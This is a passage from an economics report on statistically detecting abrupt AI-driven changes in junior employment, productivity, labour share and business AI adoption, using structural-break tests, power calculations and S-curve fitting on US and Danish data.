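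Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the decline came first but argue that this can't account for the rest. Relative to other occupations, the most exposed ones gained about 13 percentage points in young workers' employment during the pandemic and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss, which could be a return to normal, had occurred by late 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. The table above also shows that allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference. However, the measure of sensitivity to rates dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not suit office work.

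Both sides could be right about different years. The LinkedIn job data end in December 2024, so they can't explain why the gap grew in 2025 and 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that in an earlier version of the payroll study, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 with the broadest set of controls, and that the earlier decline probably had other causes. An analyst who dated AI's effect from November 2022 would therefore probably overstate it.

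### Firms, sectors and totals

If AI were causing the decline in junior jobs, the decline should be larger at firms that use AI more. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this by linking surveys of AI use in Denmark to official employment records. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab, they found the same pattern by age as in the United States, but it was unrelated to whether employers encouraged staff to use AI. Frank and colleagues report that in a second round of the Danish research, almost everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported it, but there was still no measurable effect on earnings.

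This is probably the strongest evidence against AI as the main cause, because it compares employers instead of relying on estimates of what AI could do. But encouraging staff to use chatbots is different from redesigning junior jobs, and employees at other firms use AI too. American data point the other way. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied firms that advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to others within six quarters, because they hired more slowly, while senior employment showed no break. Such firms are unusual, and they might have cut back on juniors anyway.

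The few studies by sector also have mixed results. The Stanford lab's review cites one by Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis that linked AI exposure to rising employment in a sector up to 2024, and one by Lee Tucker that found hiring of young people fell in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, though some of that decline may have begun earlier. Both results could be true, since employment in a sector can grow while it hires fewer young people.

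The Budget Lab at Yale has repeatedly found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. This is consistent with the payroll results, because a 0.8% effect on total employment would be very hard to detect in a household survey. The Yale results count against any large effect on workers in general. Carollo and colleagues likewise think that AI has had some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and that most of the transition is still to come.

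### A trend that continues is not a break

The labour share can mislead even when the figures are not in doubt. The Stanford lab also runs a Takeoff Tracker, which rates 12 series for the whole US economy by how strongly they point to "takeoff", meaning explosive growth driven by AI. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of takeoff, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Those two were the capital share, which is the part of income that goes to owners instead of workers, and the share of software and research in business assets. Both had been rising for many years.

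In *Tracking the economic singularity*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a straight trend to each series using data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates where the series might have gone after 2019 if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only the usual random variation had continued. The lab rates a series as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of these simulations, and as mild evidence if it is between the 80th and the 95th.

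Suppose the capital share was 36% in 2010 and has risen by 0.2 points a year since, and the 95th percentile is 2 points above the 2010 level. The share reaches 38% in 2020, before ChatGPT's release, and is rated as strong evidence from then on, even though its trend hasn't changed. By 2026 it is 3.2 points above its 2010 level but still exactly on that trend. The standard model for interrupted time series would estimate both the level shift and the slope change as zero.

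The lab chose this rule because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. That makes sense for judging whether the economy is moving towards a state in which capital earns nearly all income, but we can't use it to detect a sudden change. The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

To find a jump, we must compare a series with its earlier trend extended forward. If the hypothetical sector's labour share had been falling by 0.3 percentage points a year, a drop from 60% to 58.2% would equal six years of earlier decline and would stand out. If the saving were passed on to customers, the drop to 59.3% would equal less than two and a half years of decline. As with productivity, neither drop would be visible in the national figures.

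Occupations have long-running trends that can be mistaken for effects of AI. Gan had AI models score more than 19,000 work tasks by how much they consist of producing something, such as a draft or a calculation, rather than judging whether it is right. White-collar occupations with more production of this kind grew more slowly in every period Gan examined since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. Someone with only the data after 2022 could easily have attributed the slower growth to AI, because we might expect the same pattern if AI were taking over that work.

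A continuing trend doesn't rule out AI. Suppose a sector's labour share had been falling because firms were moving work abroad. If that stopped just as AI began to push the share down at the same rate, the trend would continue unchanged even though its cause was different.

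## How much data it takes to find a break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a series, such as a shift in its level or a change in its slope. A series never follows its earlier trend exactly, so tests for breaks compare the apparent change with the usual noise in the series. A small change in a noisy series can therefore take decades to confirm.

### When the date is known

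The simplest test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, needs a date that the analyst picked before looking at the data. It fits one model to the whole series and separate models to the periods before and after the date, then checks whether the separate models fit much better. For a series that varies around a constant average, the test statistic is

W = (average after - average before)² / (s²/n + s²/m)

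Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and n and m are the numbers of observations before and after the date. If nothing changed, W exceeds the critical value of 3.84 only 5% of the time. W reaches this value exactly when the difference is at least 1.96 standard errors.

In the data that Çakır Melek and Miller used, US productivity grew 1.2% a year in the 2010s and 2.5% a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. *Tracking the New Economy* (Kahn and Rich, 2003) puts the standard deviation of annualized quarterly growth after 1996 at about 2.5 points. If that still holds, the 40 quarters of the 2010s and the 12 later quarters give W = 1.3² / (2.5²/40 + 2.5²/12), or about 2.5. Although growth more than doubled, this value is too small to rule out chance. The test's power, the probability of detecting a real change of this size, is only about one third.

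### Searching for the date

An analyst who picks the date after seeing where growth sped up has already searched the data, so 3.84 is too low a threshold. The Quandt-Andrews test calculates W for every possible date and takes the largest value. Donald Andrews worked out how large that maximum gets by chance. For one parameter, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 to about 8.7, so the best date has to show a difference of nearly three standard errors instead of two. The 1% value rises from 6.6 to 12.16, according to Hansen's *Structural Breaks* (2012).

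Even this threshold can be too low. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. The largest W was 27, which should occur less than 1% of the time without a break. But when he simulated data from the model without a break, values that large occurred 10.6% of the time. About 200 quarters is apparently a small sample for this test, and few sector series are longer.

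The test also excludes dates near the ends of the series, usually the first and last 15%, because one of the two averages would be based on very few observations. Çakır Melek and Miller's data cover 62 quarters from the beginning of 2010, so the latest break date the test could return is the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. A jump in 2024 would still affect the later average, but the estimated break date would be too early.

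Andrews designed another test for breaks at the end of a series. It measures how far the last few observations stray from the model, then does the same for every earlier stretch of equal length. With 62 quarters, there are 55 earlier stretches to compare with the last four quarters, which must stray further than at least 53 of them for the test to detect a break at the 5% level. A single extreme quarter, such as one in the 2020 lockdowns, appears in four overlapping stretches, which can be enough to keep the test from detecting a smaller jump.

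It is harder to date a break than to show that one happened. In the standard formula for a shift of size d in an average, the 95% confidence interval for the date extends

11 × (s/d)²

periods either way. The length of the series doesn't appear in the formula, so further data make the break more certain without making its date any clearer. If s is 4 points, we can date a five-point shift in quarterly growth only to within seven quarters. Several important AI models may come out in that time, and the series couldn't tell us which of them was responsible. Hansen notes that these intervals may also be too narrow when breaks are small or moderate. For his growth model, the standard method dated the break to between 1979 and 1982, while a more cautious one gave a range from 1981 to 2011.

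### Several breaks and running tests

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed methods for series with several breaks. An analyst can search for the set of dates that together leave the least variation unexplained, or find one break, split the series there and test each part again. Both methods need enough observations between breaks. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) applied modern break tests to a single sector, durable-goods manufacturing. According to Quantargo's *US Labor Productivity*, the data are monthly and run from March 1947 to April 2001, a total of 650 observations. The Census Bureau's AI adoption series has only 24 readings between its two changes of wording.

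Someone who watches for a jump as it happens will want to test again whenever a new figure arrives. Doing this with an ordinary 5% test will sooner or later produce a false alarm, because each new figure is another opportunity for chance. Running tests such as CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, allow for the repetition. One version keeps the total

C(t) = max(0, C(t-1) + x(t) - 0.5)

where x(t) is how far the new figure lies above the old average, in standard deviations. As long as nothing changes, subtracting 0.5 each time keeps pulling the total back to zero. After a lasting rise it climbs, and the analyst raises the alarm when it passes a limit, such as 4. A second total watches for falls.

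If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a limit of 4 gives a false alarm about once every 168 figures, or 42 years of quarterly data. On average, the alarm goes off three quarters after a shift of two standard deviations, eight quarters after a shift of one, and about 74 quarters after a shift of 0.25.

### How long a change in growth takes to show

We can estimate the necessary wait in advance. Suppose a sector's growth shifts by d points at a known date, its earlier average is known exactly, and the noise in each quarter is independent. The average of m quarters has a standard error of s/√m. To have an 80% chance of passing a 5% test, the shift must be 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 that the test requires plus 0.84 as a margin for bad luck. This takes

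m = (2.8 × s / d)²

quarters.

| Standard deviation of quarterly growth | Shift of 1 point | Shift of 2 points | Shift of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 49 quarters | 12 quarters | 2 quarters |
| 4 points | 125 quarters | 31 quarters | 5 quarters |
| 8 points | 502 quarters | 125 quarters | 20 quarters |

The first row is close to national productivity growth around 2000, and the second is close to its postwar average. A sector's growth is usually noisier than the nation's, because shocks to different sectors partly cancel in the total. If an economy had twenty equal sectors with independent noise, each would be about 4.5 times as noisy as the total, so a national figure of 2.5 would imply 11 for each sector. Real sectors share some of their shocks, so 8 is plausible for a volatile sector.

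In the information sector, output per worker grew six percentage points faster in the year to mid-2026 than its average rate since 2010. Averaging four quarters halves the noise of a single quarter, so the difference is statistically significant only if s is below about six points. Even then, the test would overstate the significance, because we would have picked the sector partly for its fast growth.

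The formula also understates the data needed because analysts have to estimate the earlier average, which adds noise. With s at 4 points and 60 earlier quarters, a two-point shift takes 66 quarters to detect instead of 31. A test for a one-point shift never reaches 80% power, however long we wait, because the earlier average is too uncertain. If the break date is also unknown, the Quandt-Andrews test's higher critical value raises the data requirement by roughly another 80%.

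In the hypothetical sector described earlier, a level shift raises productivity by 3.1% within two quarters, which adds about 6.2 points to annualised growth for half a year. A test of those two quarters has a 59% chance of detecting the change if s is 4 points, and a 19% chance if s is 8 points. Unlike with a lasting change in growth, waiting doesn't improve these odds, because growth returns to its old rate while new shocks keep moving the level. With s at 4 points, three years of ordinary noise typically moves the level by about 3.5%, which is more than the jump. Waiting helps only if the noise consists of temporary errors around a steady path.

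### How long a change in adoption takes to show

The noise in an adoption survey is mostly temporary, since it comes from which firms happen to answer. Measured adoption rose by 2.7 points in information and 3.9 points in finance up to spring 2026, but neither rise was statistically significant. If the Census Bureau used the 5% level, the standard errors of these changes were at least 1.4 and 2.0 points. Adoption would then have had to rise by at least 3.9 points in information and 5.6 in finance to have an 80% chance of detection. A real jump of ten points or more would probably have been detected in both sectors.

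Slope changes need more readings. If we fit a straight line to m evenly spaced readings, each with independent noise s, the standard error of its slope is

s × √(12 / (m(m² - 1)))

per interval. The table applies this to a fortnightly survey in which each sector reading has a standard error of 2 points.

| Readings since the change | Time | Standard error of slope, points per year | Smallest slope change with 80% power, points per year |
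|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 weeks | 12.4 | 35 |
| 13 | Half a year | 3.9 | 11 |
| 26 | One year | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| 52 | Two years | 0.5 | 1.3 |

Doubling the number of readings cuts the error in the estimated slope by a factor of almost three, because there are more readings and they cover a longer period. An acceleration from two points a year to six would take about a year to detect if we knew the earlier slope. If we had to estimate that slope from only one year of readings, the smallest change we could detect after another year would be 5.4 points a year.

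### Noise that carries over

The calculations so far assume that one period's noise reveals nothing about the next. Economic series often have autocorrelation, meaning that a high figure tends to follow another high figure. Each new observation then partly repeats the last one and adds less information. If the correlation between neighbouring observations is ρ and fades steadily with distance, a long average needs

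(1 + ρ) / (1 - ρ)

times as many observations to be equally precise. A correlation of 0.5 triples the requirement, so a shift that would take five quarters to detect takes about fifteen. At 0.8, the requirement is nine times as large.

Ignoring autocorrelation produces false breaks. When ρ is 0.5, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 26% of the time, because an ordinary run of high figures can look like a lasting change.

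The Census survey has a similar problem. The same panels answer repeatedly, so its 26 readings a year provide less information about the level of adoption than 26 new samples would.

### False alarms across sectors

Testing each of twenty independent sectors at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false break (1 - 0.95²⁰) if nothing has changed in any of them. Testing adoption, prices, productivity, hiring and pay in each sector would make a false break almost certain. If a report covered only the most striking series, readers couldn't tell how many others the analyst had tried.

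Suppose one of the twenty sectors really has jumped and the test has 80% power. On average, the test flags 0.8 real breaks and 0.95 false ones, so more than half of the breaks it flags are false. Testing each sector at the 0.25% level brings the chance of any false alarm back to 5%, but this requires a difference of three standard errors and about 90% more data for the same power.

Requiring two independent series in the same sector to pass at 5% gives the same protection, since 0.05 × 0.05 is 0.25%. But the two series must really be independent. Real output and productivity, for example, both depend on the sector's deflator, so one mistake in the deflator can produce a break in both.

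Sectors aren't independent either. When a recession or a new statistical method affects many of them, false breaks tend to appear at the same time, which makes them look more convincing than a single false break would.

### Two real changes in US productivity

US productivity growth has had at least two lasting changes since the Second World War. Kahn and Rich, in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, estimate that the underlying rate was 2.9% a year until 1973, 1.3% until the mid-1990s and 2.9% after that. By the power formula, given the noise in each period, a 1.6-point shift should take nearly seven years to detect in the 1970s and about five in the 1990s, even for someone who knew the date of the shift and the earlier rate.

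Economists took about that long. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the forecasts that experts published at the time. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers expected long-run growth of 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977, and lowered its estimate to 1.5% only in 1979. The average professional forecaster expected 1.6% in 1995, 1.4% in 1997, 1.7% in early 1999 and 2.4% a year later.

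A simple rule reproduces these forecasts well. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of long-run growth 11.5% of the way towards the latest figure. After a lasting shift in growth, the estimate takes almost six years to move halfway to the new rate. Moving it 22% of the way each year would shorten that to under three years, but would also make the estimate react more to noise. Edge and colleagues found that estimates made with this faster rule swung more than the published forecasts did.

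Modern tests might not have helped much. Edge and colleagues tested annual nonfarm productivity growth from 1948 to 2003 and found evidence for a single break that was significant only at about the 10% level. One reason may be that growth fell and later recovered. If we split the period at 1973 and use Kahn and Rich's rates, growth falls only from 2.9% to an average of about 1.7%, because the later average includes the recovery. A method that allows for several breaks suits this pattern better.

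Revisions caused much of the delay in the 1990s. The table shows how estimates of each year's productivity growth changed. Edge and colleagues had to fill in the fourth quarter for the earliest estimates.

| Year | Estimate the following January | Estimate two years later | Estimate in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1995 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1996 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
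| 1997 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1998 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1999 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 4.4% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

In early 1997, the data showed productivity growth of 0.2% for 1995 and 0.7% for 1996, so productivity seemed to be slowing. No test could have found the acceleration in those figures. Some of the later upward revision came from a new method of measuring output, which raised measured economic growth by 0.4 percentage points a year for 1987 to 1994 and 0.2 points for 1995 to 1998. By itself, the new method made the acceleration look smaller because it raised growth more in the earlier years.

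Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, find that large revisions can arrive more than five years after the first estimate, and that later growth figures reduce uncertainty about a past trend even more than revisions do. Once a year's figures and all their revisions are available, about two thirds of the initial uncertainty about that year's trend in output per hour remains. After twelve more years of data, about a quarter remains. They measure uncertainty as a variance, so the margin of error is still about half its initial size at that point.

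Adding other data series can shorten the time it takes to detect a break. Economic theory suggests that pay and consumption, each adjusted for prices and divided by hours worked, should follow the same long-run trend as productivity. In their 2003 paper, Kahn and Rich estimated the probability that the economy was in a period of fast growth. When they used only productivity and hours worked, the probability was still about 0.5 in 2002. When they added pay and consumption, it passed 0.9 with data up to early 1999. They used revised data, but in a later study they repeated the analysis with the figures available at the time and still detected the change within two years.

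The fuller model also gave more false alarms. Its estimated probability of fast growth would have been 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but later data reduced all three to 0.10 or less. In 2005 it signaled a return to slow growth after pay had risen little. Revised figures showed that pay had risen more, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the signal a false alarm. It may have been right, since Goto and colleagues estimate that trend growth in output per hour declined steeply after 2000 and was close to 1% by 2022.

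Economists who agreed that productivity growth sped up in the 1990s still disagreed about which industries were responsible. Nordhaus (2002) describes Robert Gordon's argument that, after corrections for the business cycle and changes in measurement, productivity growth hadn't recovered at all outside the computer industry. Others found that the gains had spread to industries that bought computers. A similar dispute seems likely if AI raises national productivity, because national figures alone don't show which sectors changed.

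### Comparing exposed and unexposed sectors

Many of the events that disturb a sector's series affect the whole economy, so the main remedy is to compare sectors exposed to AI with sectors that aren't, and subtract the change in the unexposed group from the change in the exposed one. Economists call this a difference-in-differences. If productivity growth rises by 2 percentage points in exposed sectors (from 2% to 4%) and by 1.5 points in the others (from 1% to 2.5%), the estimated effect is half a point.

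The comparison reduces noise only if the groups usually move together. If both are equally noisy and the correlation between them is c, the number of quarters needed to detect a given effect changes by a factor of

2 × (1 - c)

If the correlation between the exposed group and the comparison group is 0.8, we need 40% as many quarters as we would with the exposed group alone. At 0.5 we need the same number, and if the groups are uncorrelated we need twice as many.

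The method assumes that without AI the gap between the groups would have stayed the same. Suppose employment in exposed sectors had already been falling behind by 1% a year. Three years after a major AI release, the comparison would show a 3% loss even if the release had changed nothing. Analysts therefore check whether the gap was already changing before the release. With two years of earlier quarterly figures and noise of 1 point in the gap, this check would detect a drift of 1% a year only 37% of the time. An analyst could instead estimate the earlier drift and extend it past the release, but that would add an error of nearly two points after three years.

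Another shock can hit one group harder than the other, as rising interest rates may have done in Frank and colleagues' unemployment data. A model can allow for this, but interest rates and AI use both rose after 2022, so their effects are hard to separate using data from those years.

The choice of date matters here as much as in a Chow test. Frank and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's release suddenly changed public awareness, while AI itself was improving both before and after. They therefore also searched for breaks without fixing a date, using monthly figures because quarterly averages remove noise but blur the timing.

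AI may also affect unexposed sectors. Suppose an exposed sector and an unexposed one have 1,000 workers each, and 100 people who lose their jobs in the exposed sector find work in the unexposed one. Employment falls 10% in the exposed sector and rises 10% in the unexposed one, so comparing the two gives an effect of 20 percentage points, twice the actual loss.

The comparison has only as many independent cases as there are sectors with separate shocks. Records of millions of workers don't add cases, because people in the same sector share its good and bad years. In Highfill and Samuels's study of prices, the AI-intensive group had 11 industries. With equal weights, a five-point change in one of them would move the group's average by almost half a point, whether the change was chance or a real jump. An analyst who suspects a jump in one sector should therefore compare that sector directly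 with similar but less exposed ones, even though a single sector is noisier than a group.

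## Telling a jump from the steep part of an S-curve

Many tests for a break compare a series with a straight trend. Adoption on an ordinary S-curve steepens during its first half, so these tests can find a break when nothing unusual has happened. One remedy is to compare adoption with the S-curve it was already following, but that curve is hard to identify early on.

### Two curves that start out alike

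On a logistic curve with growth rate r and ceiling K, adoption A grows at a proportional rate of

g = r(1 - A/K)

When A is a tenth of K, g is 0.9r, so growth has slowed by only 10% since the beginning. This is hard to distinguish from exponential growth, which has no ceiling. Yet the slowdown is all that early data reveal about the ceiling, since

K = A / (1 - g/r)

At 6% adoption, a slowdown of 10% implies a ceiling of 60%, while a slowdown of 20% implies a ceiling of 30%.

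The next table shows two curves that both go from 2% to 10% in four years. The first has an r of 0.49 and the second an r of 0.43.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 17.1% | 20.4% |
| 8 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| 10 | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 12 | 28.8% | 71.2% |

In the first four years, the curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 1 to 3 points in a Census estimate for a single sector. The first curve is steepest after 5.4 years and the second after 8.9. An analyst who assumed a ceiling of 30% and then saw 36.7% adoption in year 8 would probably report a jump, even though the second curve's r never changed.

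### How far off estimated ceilings are

Early data are good for estimating an S-curve's growth rate but bad for estimating its ceiling. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) simulates logistic growth with a fixed number of observations. Taking them all from the early and middle parts of the curve gives a more precise estimate of the growth rate than spreading them over the whole curve, but it leaves an extremely wide range of possible ceilings.

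The errors also tend to go in one direction. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) find in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that when a curve is fitted to data from before the midpoint, the estimated ceiling tends towards twice the current level and the estimated midpoint towards the present. For example, according to *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022), Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census data for 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could not exceed 197 million. That ceiling was just over twice the 1910 count of about 92 million. The 2020 census counted 331 million people.

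Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the S-curve's midpoint as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth slows unusually early.

Modis, who has fitted at least 15,000 S-curves, is more optimistic in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He relies on error tables from Debecker and Modis's *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), which simulated some 35,000 fits. If the data cover about half the curve and each figure is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling has an error of ±20% at 95% confidence. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives an error of only ±2.8% for US crude oil production, using the traditional method with 85% of the curve covered.

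We can't know how much of the curve the data cover without knowing the ceiling. Suppose adoption is at 25% and the fit gives a ceiling of 50%. The data then appear to cover half the curve, so the error table gives a range of 40% to 60% for the ceiling, even if the true ceiling is 90%. Fits are biased towards low ceilings, so Modis fits the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast for American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he points out was within the expected error.

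Knowing the growth rate from elsewhere should help in estimating the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy readings from before the midpoint and estimated the ceiling 500 times. The average estimate was 88% of the true ceiling when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 104% when they treated it as known. But they assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and twice its true value. Even with no data, the average estimate would have been exactly right, so these averages make the method look more accurate than it is.

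Later adopters may also differ from early ones, in which case even perfect early data can't show where adoption will level off. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports OECD figures showing that 52% of large firms used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all firms. Large firms' experience may be a poor guide to how many small firms will ever find AI useful.

The OECD expects about 45% of all firms to use AI by the end of the decade, unless governments do more to support adoption. Starting from 20% in 2025, an S-curve with an r of 0.5 reaches 45% in 2030 if its ceiling is 50%, and 76% if its ceiling is 100%.

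### Percentage points and log-odds

For a logistic curve,

ln(A / (K - A)) = r(t - t0)

so the left side rises in a straight line with slope r. If the ceiling is 100%, the left side is the log-odds, the logarithm of adopters divided by non-adopters. An S-curve that steepens in percentage points can therefore be perfectly steady in log-odds.

The Census figures show how much the choice of scale matters. In the table, the figures for the first period come from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) and are based on the old, narrower question. Those for the other two periods come from Kent Applied and are based on the broader question.

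| | September 2023 to October 2025 | November 2025 to mid-July 2026 | November 2025 to early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 3.7% to 10% | 17.3% to 21.5% | 17.3% to 24.6% |
| Percentage points per month | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Log-odds per year | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

In July, adoption was growing twice as fast as before in percentage points but a fifth more slowly in log-odds. By October, it was growing almost three times as fast as before in percentage points and at the same pace as before in log-odds. The definition of a jump depends on r, so the log-odds comparison is the relevant one, and it gives no reason to think that adoption jumped.

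The first rate could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.54, because the 10% is rounded and could be anything from 9.5% to 10.5%. Comparing averages of six surveys instead of single readings lowers the last rate slightly, to 0.48.

The assumed ceiling matters more. If we assume for both questions that only 60% of firms will ever use AI, r rises from 0.53 in the first period to 0.61 in the second. But the two questions probably have different ceilings, since many firms could use AI for marketing without ever using it in production. With ceilings of 30% for production and 60% for any function, r is 0.61 in both periods.

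The scale also affects how we judge the acceleration before the survey question changed. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted two connected straight lines to the old series and estimated their meeting point from the data. The slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, a factor of 3.7. At the adoption rates of the time, the slope in log-odds rose from roughly 0.27 to 0.6 a year, a little more than double. If a jump means three years' growth in one year, the acceleration counts as a jump in percentage points but not in log-odds.

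Two straight lines fitted to a steady S-curve would also show some increase in slope. A logistic curve from 3.7% to 10% over the same 25 months rises by about 2.3 points a year in the first half and 3.7 in the second. The increase Poleg found is much larger, so growth probably did speed up by more than a steady S-curve would produce. He calls the break exploratory because he searched the data for its date and neighbouring readings may be correlated.

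### A procedure for finding a jump

An analyst can test for a jump without knowing the whole curve:

1. Choose a baseline period in which the survey question stayed the same.
2. Fit a straight line to ln(A / (K - A)) over that period, once for each ceiling that seems possible.
3. Extend the lines and calculate a 95% forecast band around each. Keep the range that covers all the bands.
4. If several successive readings fall outside that range, compare the new r with the old one. Call the change a jump only if it also meets the definition, such as three years' growth in one.

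The national rate serves as a test case. The baseline is the 13 readings up to 3 May 2026, whose log-odds rise by 0.37 a year. The table shows forecasts that assume a ceiling of 100%.

| Survey period ending | Forecast | 95% band | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | 21.1% | 19.7–22.6% | 21.8% |
| 9 August | 21.4% | 19.9–22.9% | 22.4% |
| 23 August | 21.6% | 20.1–23.2% | 23.2% |
| 6 September | 21.9% | 20.3–23.6% | 23.8% |
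| 20 September | 22.1% | 20.4–23.9% | 23.8% |
| 4 October | 22.4% | 20.6–24.2% | 24.6% |

Only the readings for 6 September and 4 October lie outside the band, and they aren't consecutive, because one reading between them lies inside it. But all six readings since the baseline were above their forecasts, and their average, 23.3%, is just above its own band of 20.5% to 23.1%. Adoption had probably sped up since the spring. The change was too small to count as a jump, because log-odds rose by 0.63 a year from mid-May to October, only 1.7 times the baseline rate.

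The ceiling barely affects such a short forecast. For early October, ceilings of 100%, 50% and 30% give forecasts of 22.4%, 22.2% and 21.9%, and widening the range to cover all three bands lowers its bottom by only 0.1 points. For February 2029, the same ceilings give 41%, 36% and 28%, so the procedure works best within months of the baseline. The baseline should stay fixed during that time, because refitting the line after every survey would gradually absorb a slow jump into the trend.

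Three readings in a row above the band are weaker evidence than three independent readings would be, because if the baseline is slightly too flat, every later forecast will be too low. In this trial, the errors of neighbouring forecasts have a correlation of about 0.6. Waiting for six readings in a row, one from each Census panel, gives better protection against an unusual panel but takes 12 weeks.

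A change in a single sector has to be much larger to be detected. Suppose a sector's readings have a standard error of 2 points, and the line fitted to 13 baseline readings forecasts 37% for the eleventh reading after them. The band around that forecast runs from about 30% to 45%, so adoption could be seven points above the forecast and still fall inside it. A longer baseline would narrow the band, but the changes in the survey's wording make it hard to get one.

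### Joining series when the question changes

To get a longer baseline, an analyst has to join the old series to the new one. A simple way is to add a level term to the line:

ln(A / (K - A)) = b0 + b1 t + b2 D(t)

D is 0 under the old question and 1 under the new one, so b2 measures the step between them. When the question changed in November 2025, the national log-odds rose by about 0.63 in the six weeks between the last old reading and the first new one. Ordinary growth of 0.5 a year accounts for about 0.06 of this, which leaves about 0.57 for b2. The equation assumes the same growth rate, r, before and after the change, but adoption measured by a broader question may also have a different r and ceiling.

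Each sector needs its own level term. Multiplying Allen's old figures by the national ratio of 1.8 gives 8.5% for manufacturing and 41% for professional services, but the results from the new question were 12.2% and 33.2%. A common step in log-odds doesn't work either, because the steps were about 1.04 in manufacturing and 0.53 in professional services.

A ratio from another country can give a worse estimate. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) found that about five times as many European firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. Based on the European relationship, 45% of US firms should have been using AI for some purpose in October 2025, but 17% reported doing so in response to the new Census question. The European survey lists eight AI technologies while the Census Bureau asks one general question, which may explain part of the gap.

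Asking a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one would be much better. With 10,000 answers to each question, a single fortnightly survey would have measured the national step with a standard error of about 0.04, ignoring the survey's weighting. For a sector with 1,000 answers across both questions, the standard error would have been about 0.19 after one survey and 0.08 after six, so three months of overlap would have been enough for many sectors.

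Without an overlap, a series from another source can help if its method didn't change at the same time. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes data on businesses that pay for AI. Paid use jumped early on, after ChatGPT's launch, and then rose steadily through November 2025. That steady rise supports the view that the new wording caused the step in the Census figures.

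The share of businesses paying for AI passed half by September 2026, about twice the Census rate, so the payment and Census series evidently measure different things or different firms. Payment data also miss free tools. In a Goldman Sachs survey reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 73% of small-business owners who used AI either used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. If a popular free tool started charging, paid adoption could jump without any change in use.

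The second wording change, from "AI" to "Super Intelligence", seems to have produced a much smaller step. Extending the mid-May to early October line gives 24.8% and 25.3% for the next two surveys, and the actual figures were 24.2% and 25.0%. The average shortfall of about half a point is well within the forecast error. Two readings are too few to rule out a modest effect, especially since more firms answered that they didn't know.

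### A second wave of adoption

A series can also diverge from its fitted curve because a second curve has started. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, shows two logistic steps in the spread of COVID-19 in America between March and July 2020. Sandberg and colleagues mention a data scientist whose logistic curve fitted US cases very well in April and then stopped fitting.

AI use could follow the same pattern if firms first adopt chatbots and later agents. Suppose chatbots can take over 30% of a sector's tasks and agents another 40%. Both spread with an r of 1, but agents reach their midpoint six years later.

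| Year | Chatbots | Agents | Total | Rise in total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.9% | 0.3% | 22.2% | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 26.4% | 0.7% | 27.1% | 4.9 points |
| 6 | 28.6% | 1.9% | 30.5% | 3.3 points |
| 7 | 29.5% | 4.8% | 34.2% | 3.8 points |
| 8 | 29.8% | 10.8% | 40.6% | 6.3 points |
| 9 | 29.9% | 20.0% | 49.9% | 9.4 points |

Fitting a single S-curve to the first five years gives a ceiling close to 30%. The total passes that ceiling in year 6 and is more than ten points above it by year 8, which could be mistaken for a structural break. Measuring growth in log-odds, with a ceiling of 100%, avoids this mistake because each year's growth in the table is then less than double the previous year's.

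This timing is plausible. Modis calculates that growth follows a regular wave when a new process is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%, and the two curves here are close to that.

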